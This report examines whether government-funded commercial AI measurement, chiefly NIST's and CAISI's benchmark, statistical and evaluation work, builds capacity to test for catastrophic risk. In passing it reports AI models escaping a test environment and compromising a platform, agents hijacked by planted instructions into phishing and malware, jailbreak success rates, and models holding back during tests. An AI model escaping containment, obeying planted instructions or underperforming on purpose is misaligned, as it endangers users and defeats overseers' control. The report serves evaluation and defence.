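# Does commercial AI measurement prepare governments to test for catastrophic risk?

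## What is the argument, and which kinds of testing does it connect?

AI measurement uses tests that other people can repeat to find out what an AI system does and how well it does it. Governments fund some of this work, largely for commercial reasons. Buyers want to compare models, manufacturers want their systems to work with those of other manufacturers, and sellers want to show that a product meets a standard. Governments have also begun to test for catastrophic risk, the possibility that an AI system contributes to mass harm, either through misuse or through its own behaviour. One argument in AI policy is that funding commercial measurement also prepares governments to test for catastrophic risk, because it pays for institutions, expert staff, test tools and legal authority that risk testers will need.

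### Kinds of testing

Commercial measurement is testing whose main purpose is to help firms build, sell, buy or connect AI systems. It includes performance tests, which score how well a system does a task. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, started a programme of such tests. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on data the developers have not seen, to lower the risk that the test items were in a model's training data. The programme's purpose, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, is to help developers understand how their models perform, and NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring to that end. The first three tasks apply image analysis to quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

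An interoperability test checks that systems from different makers can exchange data or act together as a specification requires. A Wi-Fi test, for example, checks that a laptop from one company connects to a router from another in the way the protocol specifies. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, uses the Wi-Fi protocol as an example of a standard that firms adopt because it benefits their business.

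Conformity assessment means checking whether a product meets a written standard. The maker, a laboratory or an accredited body may do the checking. For example, the CE mark on goods in Europe covers requirements on safety, health and environmental protection, and national regulators can punish a seller whose product breaks them. In 2021 the EU was proposing to require conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems. Whittlestone and Clark warned in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that industry would end up assessing itself if governments stayed out of writing the standards.

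A test for catastrophic risk can look much like a performance test. NIST's AI testing centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026, evaluates how well AI models find security holes in software, write code that exploits them, and automate cyber work more generally. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, lists both automated and human-assisted versions of these evaluations. They are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what harmful things a model can do or help a person do. Catastrophic-risk testing is wider because it also covers whether a model might cause harm through its own behaviour.

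The cyber test differs from the image-analysis test mostly in how people use the score. A company selling a model wants a high score on image analysis and will set the model up to get one, but a high score on a test of attack skills is bad news for the company. The official who reads the attack-skills result also wants to know the most the model could do for a determined user, so a score that is too low is the dangerous mistake. A buyer usually cares more about how the product performs in ordinary use.

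### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Commercial measurement builds four assets: institutions that test AI, expert staff, test tools, and legal authority.
2. Catastrophic-risk testing needs the same four assets.
3. Governments can redirect the assets to risk testing in time.
4. So funding commercial measurement helps, even for someone whose real concern is catastrophic risk.

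Step 1 combines four claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For instance, a government might have excellent test software but no right to demand a model to test.

Step 2 depends heavily on the word "same". Expert staff could include a statistician who can put error bars on a benchmark and a virologist who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but commercial measurement may well produce only the statistician. If "staff" means different things in steps 1 and 2, the conclusion doesn't follow.

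Step 3 has an early deadline. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that before anyone develops a directly catastrophic system or one that can automate AI research, governments should know when to step in. The four assets will also move at different speeds, since a testing team can copy software in an afternoon but a legislature may take years to pass a statute.

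Then there is the word "helps" in step 4, which can mean at least three things:

- **(a)** Commercial measurement is better than building nothing.
- **(b)** It shortens the time to a working risk-testing programme.
- **(c)** It is as good as funding risk testing directly.

These claims need different evidence. For (a), it is enough to show that something useful carries over and that it outweighs any harm, such as false reassurance from a test that measures the wrong thing. For (b), one has to show that a government with commercial testers gets working risk tests sooner than it would have without them. Claim (c) compares two uses of the same money, so showing that many assets carried over would not establish it, because the same money spent directly on risk testing might have bought more.

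### Why people who disagree about the risk can both accept it

A little algebra helps here. Suppose a government has one budget to spend. Let $C$ be the commercial value of spending it on commercial measurement. Let $R$ be the expected value of the readiness it would buy if it went to risk testing, meaning the chance that the government will need that readiness times what it would then be worth. And let $t$ be the share of that readiness that commercial measurement yields as a by-product. Commercial measurement is then worth $C + tR$, direct risk testing is worth $R$, and the commercial route comes out at least level when

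$$t \ge 1 - \frac{C}{R}.$$

Somebody who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has a small $R$. If $R$ is below $C$, the right-hand side is negative, and commercial measurement is the better choice even if nothing transfers. Any transfer adds protection against catastrophe at no extra cost. This person can support the spending without conceding anything about the danger of AI, which is a large part of the argument's political appeal.

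If someone puts $R$ at twenty times $C$, $t$ must be at least 0.95, which is high for a by-product. This calculation ignores any commercial value of risk testing itself, which would raise the threshold further. On risk alone, claim (a) requires $t$ above zero and claim (c) requires $t$ of at least 1. Claim (b) can't be expressed as a condition on $t$, because the formula doesn't include time.

The worried person would accept the argument mostly because the alternative may be worse. If a legislature will pay to measure productivity but not to test for mass harm, the realistic alternative to commercial measurement is no measurement, so any $t$ above zero is a gain. This supports (a), and perhaps (b), but not (c), although it is easy to mistake support for (a) or (b) for support for (c).

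People close to the study of extreme risks wrote two of the published arguments most similar to this one. Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Clark at the AI company Anthropic. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded Cihon's report, which counts existential threats to human life among the dangers of lax oversight. We can't tell from an author's employer or funder how likely the author thinks catastrophe is, but none of these three dismisses it.

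Concern about catastrophe can also lead to demands that go beyond voluntary testing. *The Closing Window* agrees that governments must track AI capabilities, ideally with accurate threat models (accounts of how the harm would come about) and benchmarks to match, but adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Its minimum list includes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, as well as protection for whistleblowers, none of which a voluntary performance test provides.

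### Close relatives of the argument

Neither Cihon nor Whittlestone and Clark make the whole four-step argument, though Whittlestone and Clark come closer. They argue that governments know too little about AI to govern it, and propose that governments measure AI systems continually and do the central part of the work themselves. They give three reasons for doing that part in-house. First, the results will fit policy better. Second, the public sector will gain people who can analyse advanced technology and advise other parts of government. Third, the infrastructure will later serve other purposes, which will make governments less dependent on outsiders. The second and third reasons are steps 1 and 3 of the argument, applied to staff and tools.

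They also mix commercial and protective aims on purpose. One of their suggested pilot projects would fund better assessment methods in commercially important areas, such as certain types of computer vision, to speed up progress and sales. Another would record cases of harm from AI across a country. They list early warning of risks among the eventual uses. They suggest that the indirect benefits, namely expertise and infrastructure inside government, may exceed the direct ones.

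The argument's best concrete example is bias in face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The project built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed earlier. NIST then examined more than a hundred systems itself, found significant demographic disparities, and published about 1,200 pages of further technical analysis. So a public measurement asset was also used to expose a harm. But that harm was a matter of accuracy, which is close to what face-recognition tests already measure, while the risk from biological weapons is much further from it.

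Whittlestone and Clark attach conditions that the simple version of the argument tends to leave out. They predict that if governments don't build measurement capacity, private funders will build it around narrow commercial interests. They also worry that a measurement body might never connect to the parts of government that make decisions. In a footnote, they say they aren't asking for privileged access to companies' systems, so governments would examine what an ordinary customer can buy. That may be enough for commercial measurement, but it is a serious gap for risk testing, where a government would often want to see a model before release.

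Cihon, writing about international standards, argues that agreement on definitions and measurement can come first and enforced agreement can follow. His examples are nuclear test bans and the protection of the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention provided the framework for the later, enforced Montreal Protocol. He proposes a standard for assessing the capabilities of AI systems, which could help gauge how dangerous a system is and support later treaties. He compares it to the existing standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, and adds that the fundamental research has to come before such a standard.

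The ozone case supports starting with measurement and adding binding commitments later. It gives weaker support for starting with commercial aims and turning to safety later, because the states that signed the Vienna Convention were trying to protect the ozone layer from the start.

Cihon also explains why commercial demand might produce the wrong assets. Some standards, such as those for interoperability, pose a coordination problem. For example, everyone gains from phones that can call each other, so once an institution has written the standard, nobody needs to enforce it. Other standards, such as those for safety in basic AI research, pose a prisoner's dilemma. Each factory, for instance, gains if the rest obey a pollution limit while it does not, so the limit holds only if somebody checks for cheating and penalizes it. Cihon thinks a safety standard for basic AI research is unlikely to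 emerge without a concerted effort, because the commercial reason to adopt a practice weakens the further it is from a market transaction.

Firms sometimes accept expensive standards of the second kind. Certification under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were more than 360,000 certifications across 171 countries in 2017. Cihon concludes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. In 2019, he found that the two leading standards bodies' work on AI was mainly about market efficiency and ethics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated that description.

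### NIST, CAISI and the changes of name

NIST is a non-regulatory agency that develops measurement methods, publishes guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. Two parts of NIST do most of the AI work relevant to this report. The Information Technology Laboratory runs general evaluation programmes, including the image-analysis tests, and CAISI leads the testing of the most capable American and foreign models.

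In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman write that excellent AI systems require excellent measurement science, and that American companies and consumers rely on NIST's measurements to develop and adopt AI. They add that CAISI's cybersecurity and biosecurity evaluations depend on research into the same methods. Their open questions cover both commerce and security, and include how to measure AI-driven productivity, whether AI can help people carry out realistic biological laboratory work, and how to tell a model's best or worst case from its average reliability. These staff, who do the testing themselves, are making step 2 of the argument as it applies to test methods.

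The centre's programme has the same mixture. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The list doesn't mention catastrophic risk by name, but the same slides include national security tests in the cyber, chemical and biological domains alongside tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chairs a taskforce on the national security tests, whose members include representatives of the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Its agreements with leading AI companies give it privileged access to models before and after release, which is more than Whittlestone and Clark asked for.

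Smaller projects lean towards commerce. An agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, supports NIST in evaluating AI at the point of federal procurement. A research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined covers evaluations that keep data private. It is meant to inform AI security work, but NIST also expects it to contribute to voluntary standards and productivity measurement.

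The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its early work included draft guidelines for developers on managing deliberate misuse of their models, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) put out for public comment. In May 2025, the Trump administration was planning a new name that kept the word "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but the name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June dropped it. Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. The centre's duties changed less. Smith's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* (2025) reported that the new body would keep similar responsibilities, including tests for national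 security risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* relayed the view of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the core mission was continuing under a new name.

CAISI began as a safety institute and took on its commercial emphasis afterwards, so any skill it has in risk testing may come from its first two years. This makes it weak evidence that commercial measurement prepares an institution to test for risk.

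The latest name comes from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that federal agencies must now prefer "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official documents. The new term covers AI in general, whatever its level of ability. CAISI so became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance, uses the new vocabulary. NIST's consortium of outside organisations had already dropped "Safety Institute" from its title in May, when its focus became measurement, innovation and adoption (ANSI, *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites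 New Members*, 2026).

After the last change, the centre still has the role that Lutnick gave it in 2025. SSTI reported that the Commerce Department had made it industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its security evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only in connection with the systems of foreign adversaries.

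## Which test tools and statistical methods serve both purposes?

An AI evaluation has much the same parts whether it is for a buyer or a security official. Someone chooses tasks, runs a model on them, scores the answers and works out how far to trust the score. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, studied the design of many published evaluations and drew up one scheme that covers tests of both mathematical reasoning and deception.

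Two official guides describe how to carry out such a run. CAISI's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March 2026, the draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at firms that build, deploy or test AI, and NIST hopes it will also inform purchasing. The practices draw on CAISI's work with American AI companies to test the most capable models.

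The second guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on AI 800-2. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a first list of agreed practices two months later, as NIST reported in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The guide is fuller than that list, but it leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that take actions with tools), judgements by subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift studies. Most catastrophic-risk testing falls into one of these categories, although the network adds that many of the guide's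 practices also apply to agents.

### Choosing tasks and keeping them secret

The tester first states the purpose of the evaluation and the exact ability to measure, then looks for existing benchmarks that fit. The International Network advises testers to check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models all score too high for testers to tell them apart. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is nearly saturated. The four models that CAISI compared in May 2026 scored between 87% and 96% on it.

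A risk tester can reuse this selection procedure unchanged, and sometimes the tasks too, especially in software. But the tester has to check whether a benchmark resembles a step in an attack, rather than a customer's work. That requires a threat model and someone who knows the subject. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, announced in August 2026, helps testers in any field build a custom evaluation, but they still have to supply the subject knowledge.

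Some tasks have to be new because no product test would include them. In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes three private test sets that CAISI built. One contains 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, and another contains sensitive biology questions. The third is a simulated office in which emails, calendar entries and documents contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent.

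Once the tasks exist, the tester has to keep them out of the models' training data, because a model that has seen the questions may score above its real ability. AITE, NIST's programme of image-analysis tests, therefore withholds its test data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations can supply unpublished datasets with tasks, and NIST publishes each model's scores with their uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests and results from one model, and NIST warns that scores on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases, but has set no dates for the phases.

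Some evidence suggests that secret tasks matter. In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which included non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Contamination could explain the gap, but DeepSeek could also have chosen benchmarks that flattered its model, and the published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

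Sequestering works just as well for a risk test, but it requires tighter security. NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't classified. A test on weapons may need classified storage and cleared staff, because the questions themselves could be hazardous. AITE is also voluntary, so a developer who expects an alarming result can decline to take part.

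### Connecting and isolating the model

A test harness gives a model its tasks and tools. CAISI uses Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute. In Inspect's standard agent, the model repeatedly takes an action and receives the result. CAISI used this agent to test both DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles. Each task had a budget of one million weighted tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the weighting counts each output token in full and each input token as a fraction of one. The test of ordinary programming and the test of attack skills therefore used almost the same setup, with different tasks.

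Risk testers and commercial testers both use Inspect without changing it, but this is weaker evidence for the argument about commercial spending than it looks. The UK institute that built Inspect began as a safety institute. Its risk testers made the tool general enough to serve both purposes, and commercial testers adopted it later.

Risk testers do have to change the settings. CAISI ran its capability tests of three American models, including GPT-5.5, with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Those versions aren't available to the public, so a tester needs the developer's cooperation as well as a harness. Small choices also affect scores. The maths scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment were 5–10% lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. Elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model, matters more in a risk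 test than in a product test.

Some test environments have no commercial equivalent. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Experts had to build the network, its weaknesses and the path through it. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks.

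The harness also has to isolate the model. Performance testers do this partly to protect the score, since a model may look up the answers online or find the solutions in the test files. The International Network recommends cutting off the internet where the task doesn't need it and scanning the records for cheating, and both precautions apply directly to tests for catastrophic risk.

But a barrier that keeps a model away from the test answers may not contain a model that is good at hacking. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* noted that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In October 2026 NIST's testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten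 voluntary practices for such incidents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers monitoring the agent, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking the containment before work resumes, and telling the government. The practices borrow from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so an existing standard for ordinary organisations did help here. The agencies wrote new guidance because the system being contained can now act on its own and has advanced hacking skills.

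### Repeating the run and scoring it

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run per task can mislead. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, with each task repeated five times. The runs showed that models with identical accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets the user work around them, while another fails on different tasks in each run.

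Better statistics can reduce the cost of repeating tests. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a statistical model of test scores that uses five trials per task to produce estimates close to those from 80. Commercial and risk testers can both use the model without changes.

What the risk tester changes is the summary. A buyer usually wants the average success rate, but an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

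$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts and on average reached step 17 of 32. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success. Both the average and the 65% come from the same records, so the tester doesn't need to collect more data.

Software can score many tasks in both commercial and catastrophic-risk tests. On PortBench, it counts how many hidden checks the rewritten program passes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Its software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. When no simple check exists, testers often have another AI model grade the answers, and the International Network tells them to compare a sample of its grades with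 human grades.

In biology, human graders are the scarce resource, because judging whether an answer is correct takes specialists. CAISI's biology set recorded whether a model answered a sensitive question and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. Finding out whether the answer would help anybody takes an uplift study, and NIST is accepting comments on its draft guidance for such studies until 22 February 2027.

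### How sure to be of an average

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a benchmark score can be used to estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the specific questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the tester has seen only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't establish whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

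Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.8 percentage points either way. Now suppose the tasks come in 40 groups of five, say five from each of 40 software projects, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. A model that solves one task from a project is then likelier to solve the others. The variance grows by a factor of

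$$1+(5-1)\times 0.5=3,$$

so the margin grows by $\sqrt{3}$, to about 11.8 points. The 200 tasks carry as much information as 67 independent ones.

SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, has 489 tasks from only 12 code repositories. CAISI reports GLM-5.2's score as 75.3 ± 2.0, which matches the standard error from the formula for independent tasks. That margin is probably too narrow for predicting performance on other repositories. With 12 groups of equal size, a correlation of only 0.05 between tasks from the same repository would triple the variance. A policy that treats a particular score as the danger threshold would understate the uncertainty in the same way.

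Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other sciences that few AI testers use. In a simple version, the chance that model $i$ solves question $j$ depends on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $\delta_j$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

The method treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. Averaging over the whole curve, rather than only the questions in the test, gives an estimate of generalized accuracy.

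They tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averaging but had narrower margins of error, as NIST's *New Report* shows for GPQA-Diamond. The approach also estimates how hard each question is for AI, which helps testers spot faulty questions, and it separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. On formal logic problems, they were less consistent on any one question, but their accuracy varied less between questions. The approach requires more assumptions than plain averaging, and testers can check only some of them.

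Mixed models already work on tests with a protective purpose. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies them to the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench, with a term for each prompt because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one ability score using a related method, item response theory, which comes from the scoring of human exams. It uses the same formula to fit one scale for overall ability and another for cyber ability.

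### Reporting, and the DeepSeek evaluations

The International Network asks testers to keep full records of every run, along with the model version and all settings, so that others can check the result. A risk tester needs the same records but can't always share them, since a transcript of a successful attack may contain a working exploit. Risk reports therefore need a restricted version for officials as well as a public one. Public versions are no longer certain to appear, since CAISI's public reports have stopped.

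Two of those reports, on DeepSeek's models, assessed performance, cost and security together. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first report, from September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The second, from May 2026, covered V4 Pro.

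| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| Task sets | 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance | Nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and maths |
| Performance | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| Cost | One comparable US model was 35% cheaper on average | Cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
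| Attack skills | 40% on Cybench, against 74% for GPT-5 | 32% on CTF-Archive, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| Resistance to misuse | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | No results |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The 2025 tests also covered hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports one of the underlying results, that R1 tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. These findings would be as useful to a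 company choosing a model as to a security agency.

In the 2026 report, CAISI scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260 on its combined ability scale. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times V4 Pro's. The score for attack skills relies on the same formula more directly, because CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and used the formula to estimate the rest. CAISI also committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

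The cost comparisons are less robust because each uses only one American model. The 2025 comparison used GPT-5 mini (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). The 2026 comparison used GPT-5.4 mini, the only model that met CAISI's criteria for similar ability and price, and DeepSeek had the cost advantage. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the first report showed that "American AI dominates", a broader claim than a comparison of seven models can support.

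The two reports show that one team can use shared methods to measure both commercial value and some security risks, but not that it can measure the risk of mass harm. Hacking puzzles are a limited kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, and neither report includes a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Rare failures and worst cases

Methods for averages, then, transfer well to risk testing. Rare failures and worst cases need more, partly because of simple arithmetic.

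If a model completes 300 test runs without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. A model with failure rate $p$ has a $(1-p)^{300}$ chance of passing all 300 runs, and that chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The test can't support a stronger claim at that confidence level, since a model that fails once in 200 runs on average would still pass all 300 about a fifth of the time. In general, $n$ runs without a failure put the rate below roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs. Even at that rate, a system used a million times a day could fail ten times daily.

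Real tests are often much smaller. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running arbitrary code, in any of 41 tasks. The leading models reached it in 20 on average, so the gap is real. But if the 41 flaws are a fair sample of similar ones, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. All 41 are in the same piece of software, so even that limit is doubtful for other programs.

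At DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, 300,000 runs of a million tokens each would cost about $1 million, which a government could afford for an important question. But the bound holds only for situations like the tested ones, and that is a harder problem than cost. An attacker looks for the one input that works, and 300,000 ordinary requests may not include it.

Testing for the worst case therefore means searching for strong attacks. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, chose the strongest for each model on one set of scenarios, and measured its success on another set. This adapts a commercial practice to attacks instead of helpful prompts. The International Network tells testers to tune prompts on one part of the data, typically 70–80%, and report results only from a part they haven't touched. CAISI also built a new automated system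 that invents attacks against a particular model. The public attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it withstood fewer rounds of the automated ones than the American models did. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

The form of the task can also hide a weakness in a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to build exploits step by step. The first test alone would have made the safeguards look fairly good.

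Averages also treat all failures alike, whether the model formats an answer wrongly or deletes a database. Draft AI 800-2 describes measuring a model's best or worst performance, rather than its average, as a fairly new practice that may suit high-stakes assessments. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend that testers report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. They took their methods from aviation, nuclear power and industrial control, where engineers have long had to account for rare disasters and have developed more useful methods for this purpose than AI performance testing offers.

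Monitoring after release is another way to detect rare events, because a popular system soon handles far more requests than any laboratory could run. NIST's AI 800-4, published in March 2026, describes current practices and difficulties in monitoring deployed AI systems, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. Firms already have commercial reasons to watch for faults, and a government could use the same logs and alarms to look for dangerous ones. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, which is too late for a catastrophe. It also misses a downloaded model such as GLM-5.2 when someone runs it on a private machine that sends out no logs.

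## Do benchmarking skills transfer to dangerous-capability assessment?

Test software and statistical formulas are easy to reuse, but a government also needs people who can do the testing. One objection to the argument is that assessing dangerous capabilities is a different job from benchmarking and takes five skills that commercial work seldom trains: working out how harm would come about, getting a model to perform at its full ability, running experiments with human participants, knowing biology, chemistry or hacking well enough to judge a model's answers, and noticing when a model is holding back.

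An experienced benchmarker here means someone who can do what NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks describes: pick or build a test for a stated purpose, run it the same way on several models, and report the result with a realistic margin of error. All five skills draw on this experience, but some much more than others.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

Threat modelling means working out who might cause harm with a model, what steps they would have to take, and what obstacles they would face. A benchmark score includes none of this information. In its draft guidelines on misuse, NIST says the risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, on how developers build models into applications, and on society's defences.

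Suppose that $N$ people a year make a serious attempt at one kind of mass harm, that each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and that a success does harm $H$. The expected harm per year is $NqH$. The risk that an AI model adds is the difference between the world with the model (subscript 1) and the world without it (subscript 0):

$$N_1q_1H_1 - N_0q_0H_0.$$

A capability score is at best evidence about $q_1$. It contains no information about how many people want to try or how much damage a success would do.

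Even $q_1$ is hard to estimate from a score, because an attack has stages and one of them may be much harder than the rest. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, and an unaided attacker passes each of the first four 90% of the time but the fifth only 1% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.66% of the time. Model A raises the success rate on each of the four easy stages to 100%, while model B raises only the hard stage, from 1% to 10%. A would score higher on a test that averaged the five stages, at 80% against 74%. But A raises the chance of a successful attack only to 1%, while B raises it to 6.6%.

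A benchmarker could run that test well, but would first need to know the stages and which one stops people. That knowledge comes from investigators, intelligence analysts and scientists who have done similar work for legitimate reasons.

Commercial experience of risk management might not help much with dangerous-capability assessment, partly because the word "risk" has two meanings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two families of standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Someone trained on the general standard has learned to protect an organisation's objectives, but a catastrophic-risk tester has to think about people outside the organisation.

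But Ziosi and colleagues also find that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature everywhere, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. This weakens the objection a little, because if few people are good at threat modelling for AI, a government that funded risk testing directly would also have trouble hiring them.

Even a finished threat model leaves some questions open. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. One of them pointed out that such a study has to confine its participants to one route in order to measure anything. AI that doesn't help on that route may still help on others.

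### Drawing out the most a model can do

Benchmarkers practise elicitation more than any other skill. Developers want good scores, so the people who test their models learn to try different prompts, supply tools and allow more computation.

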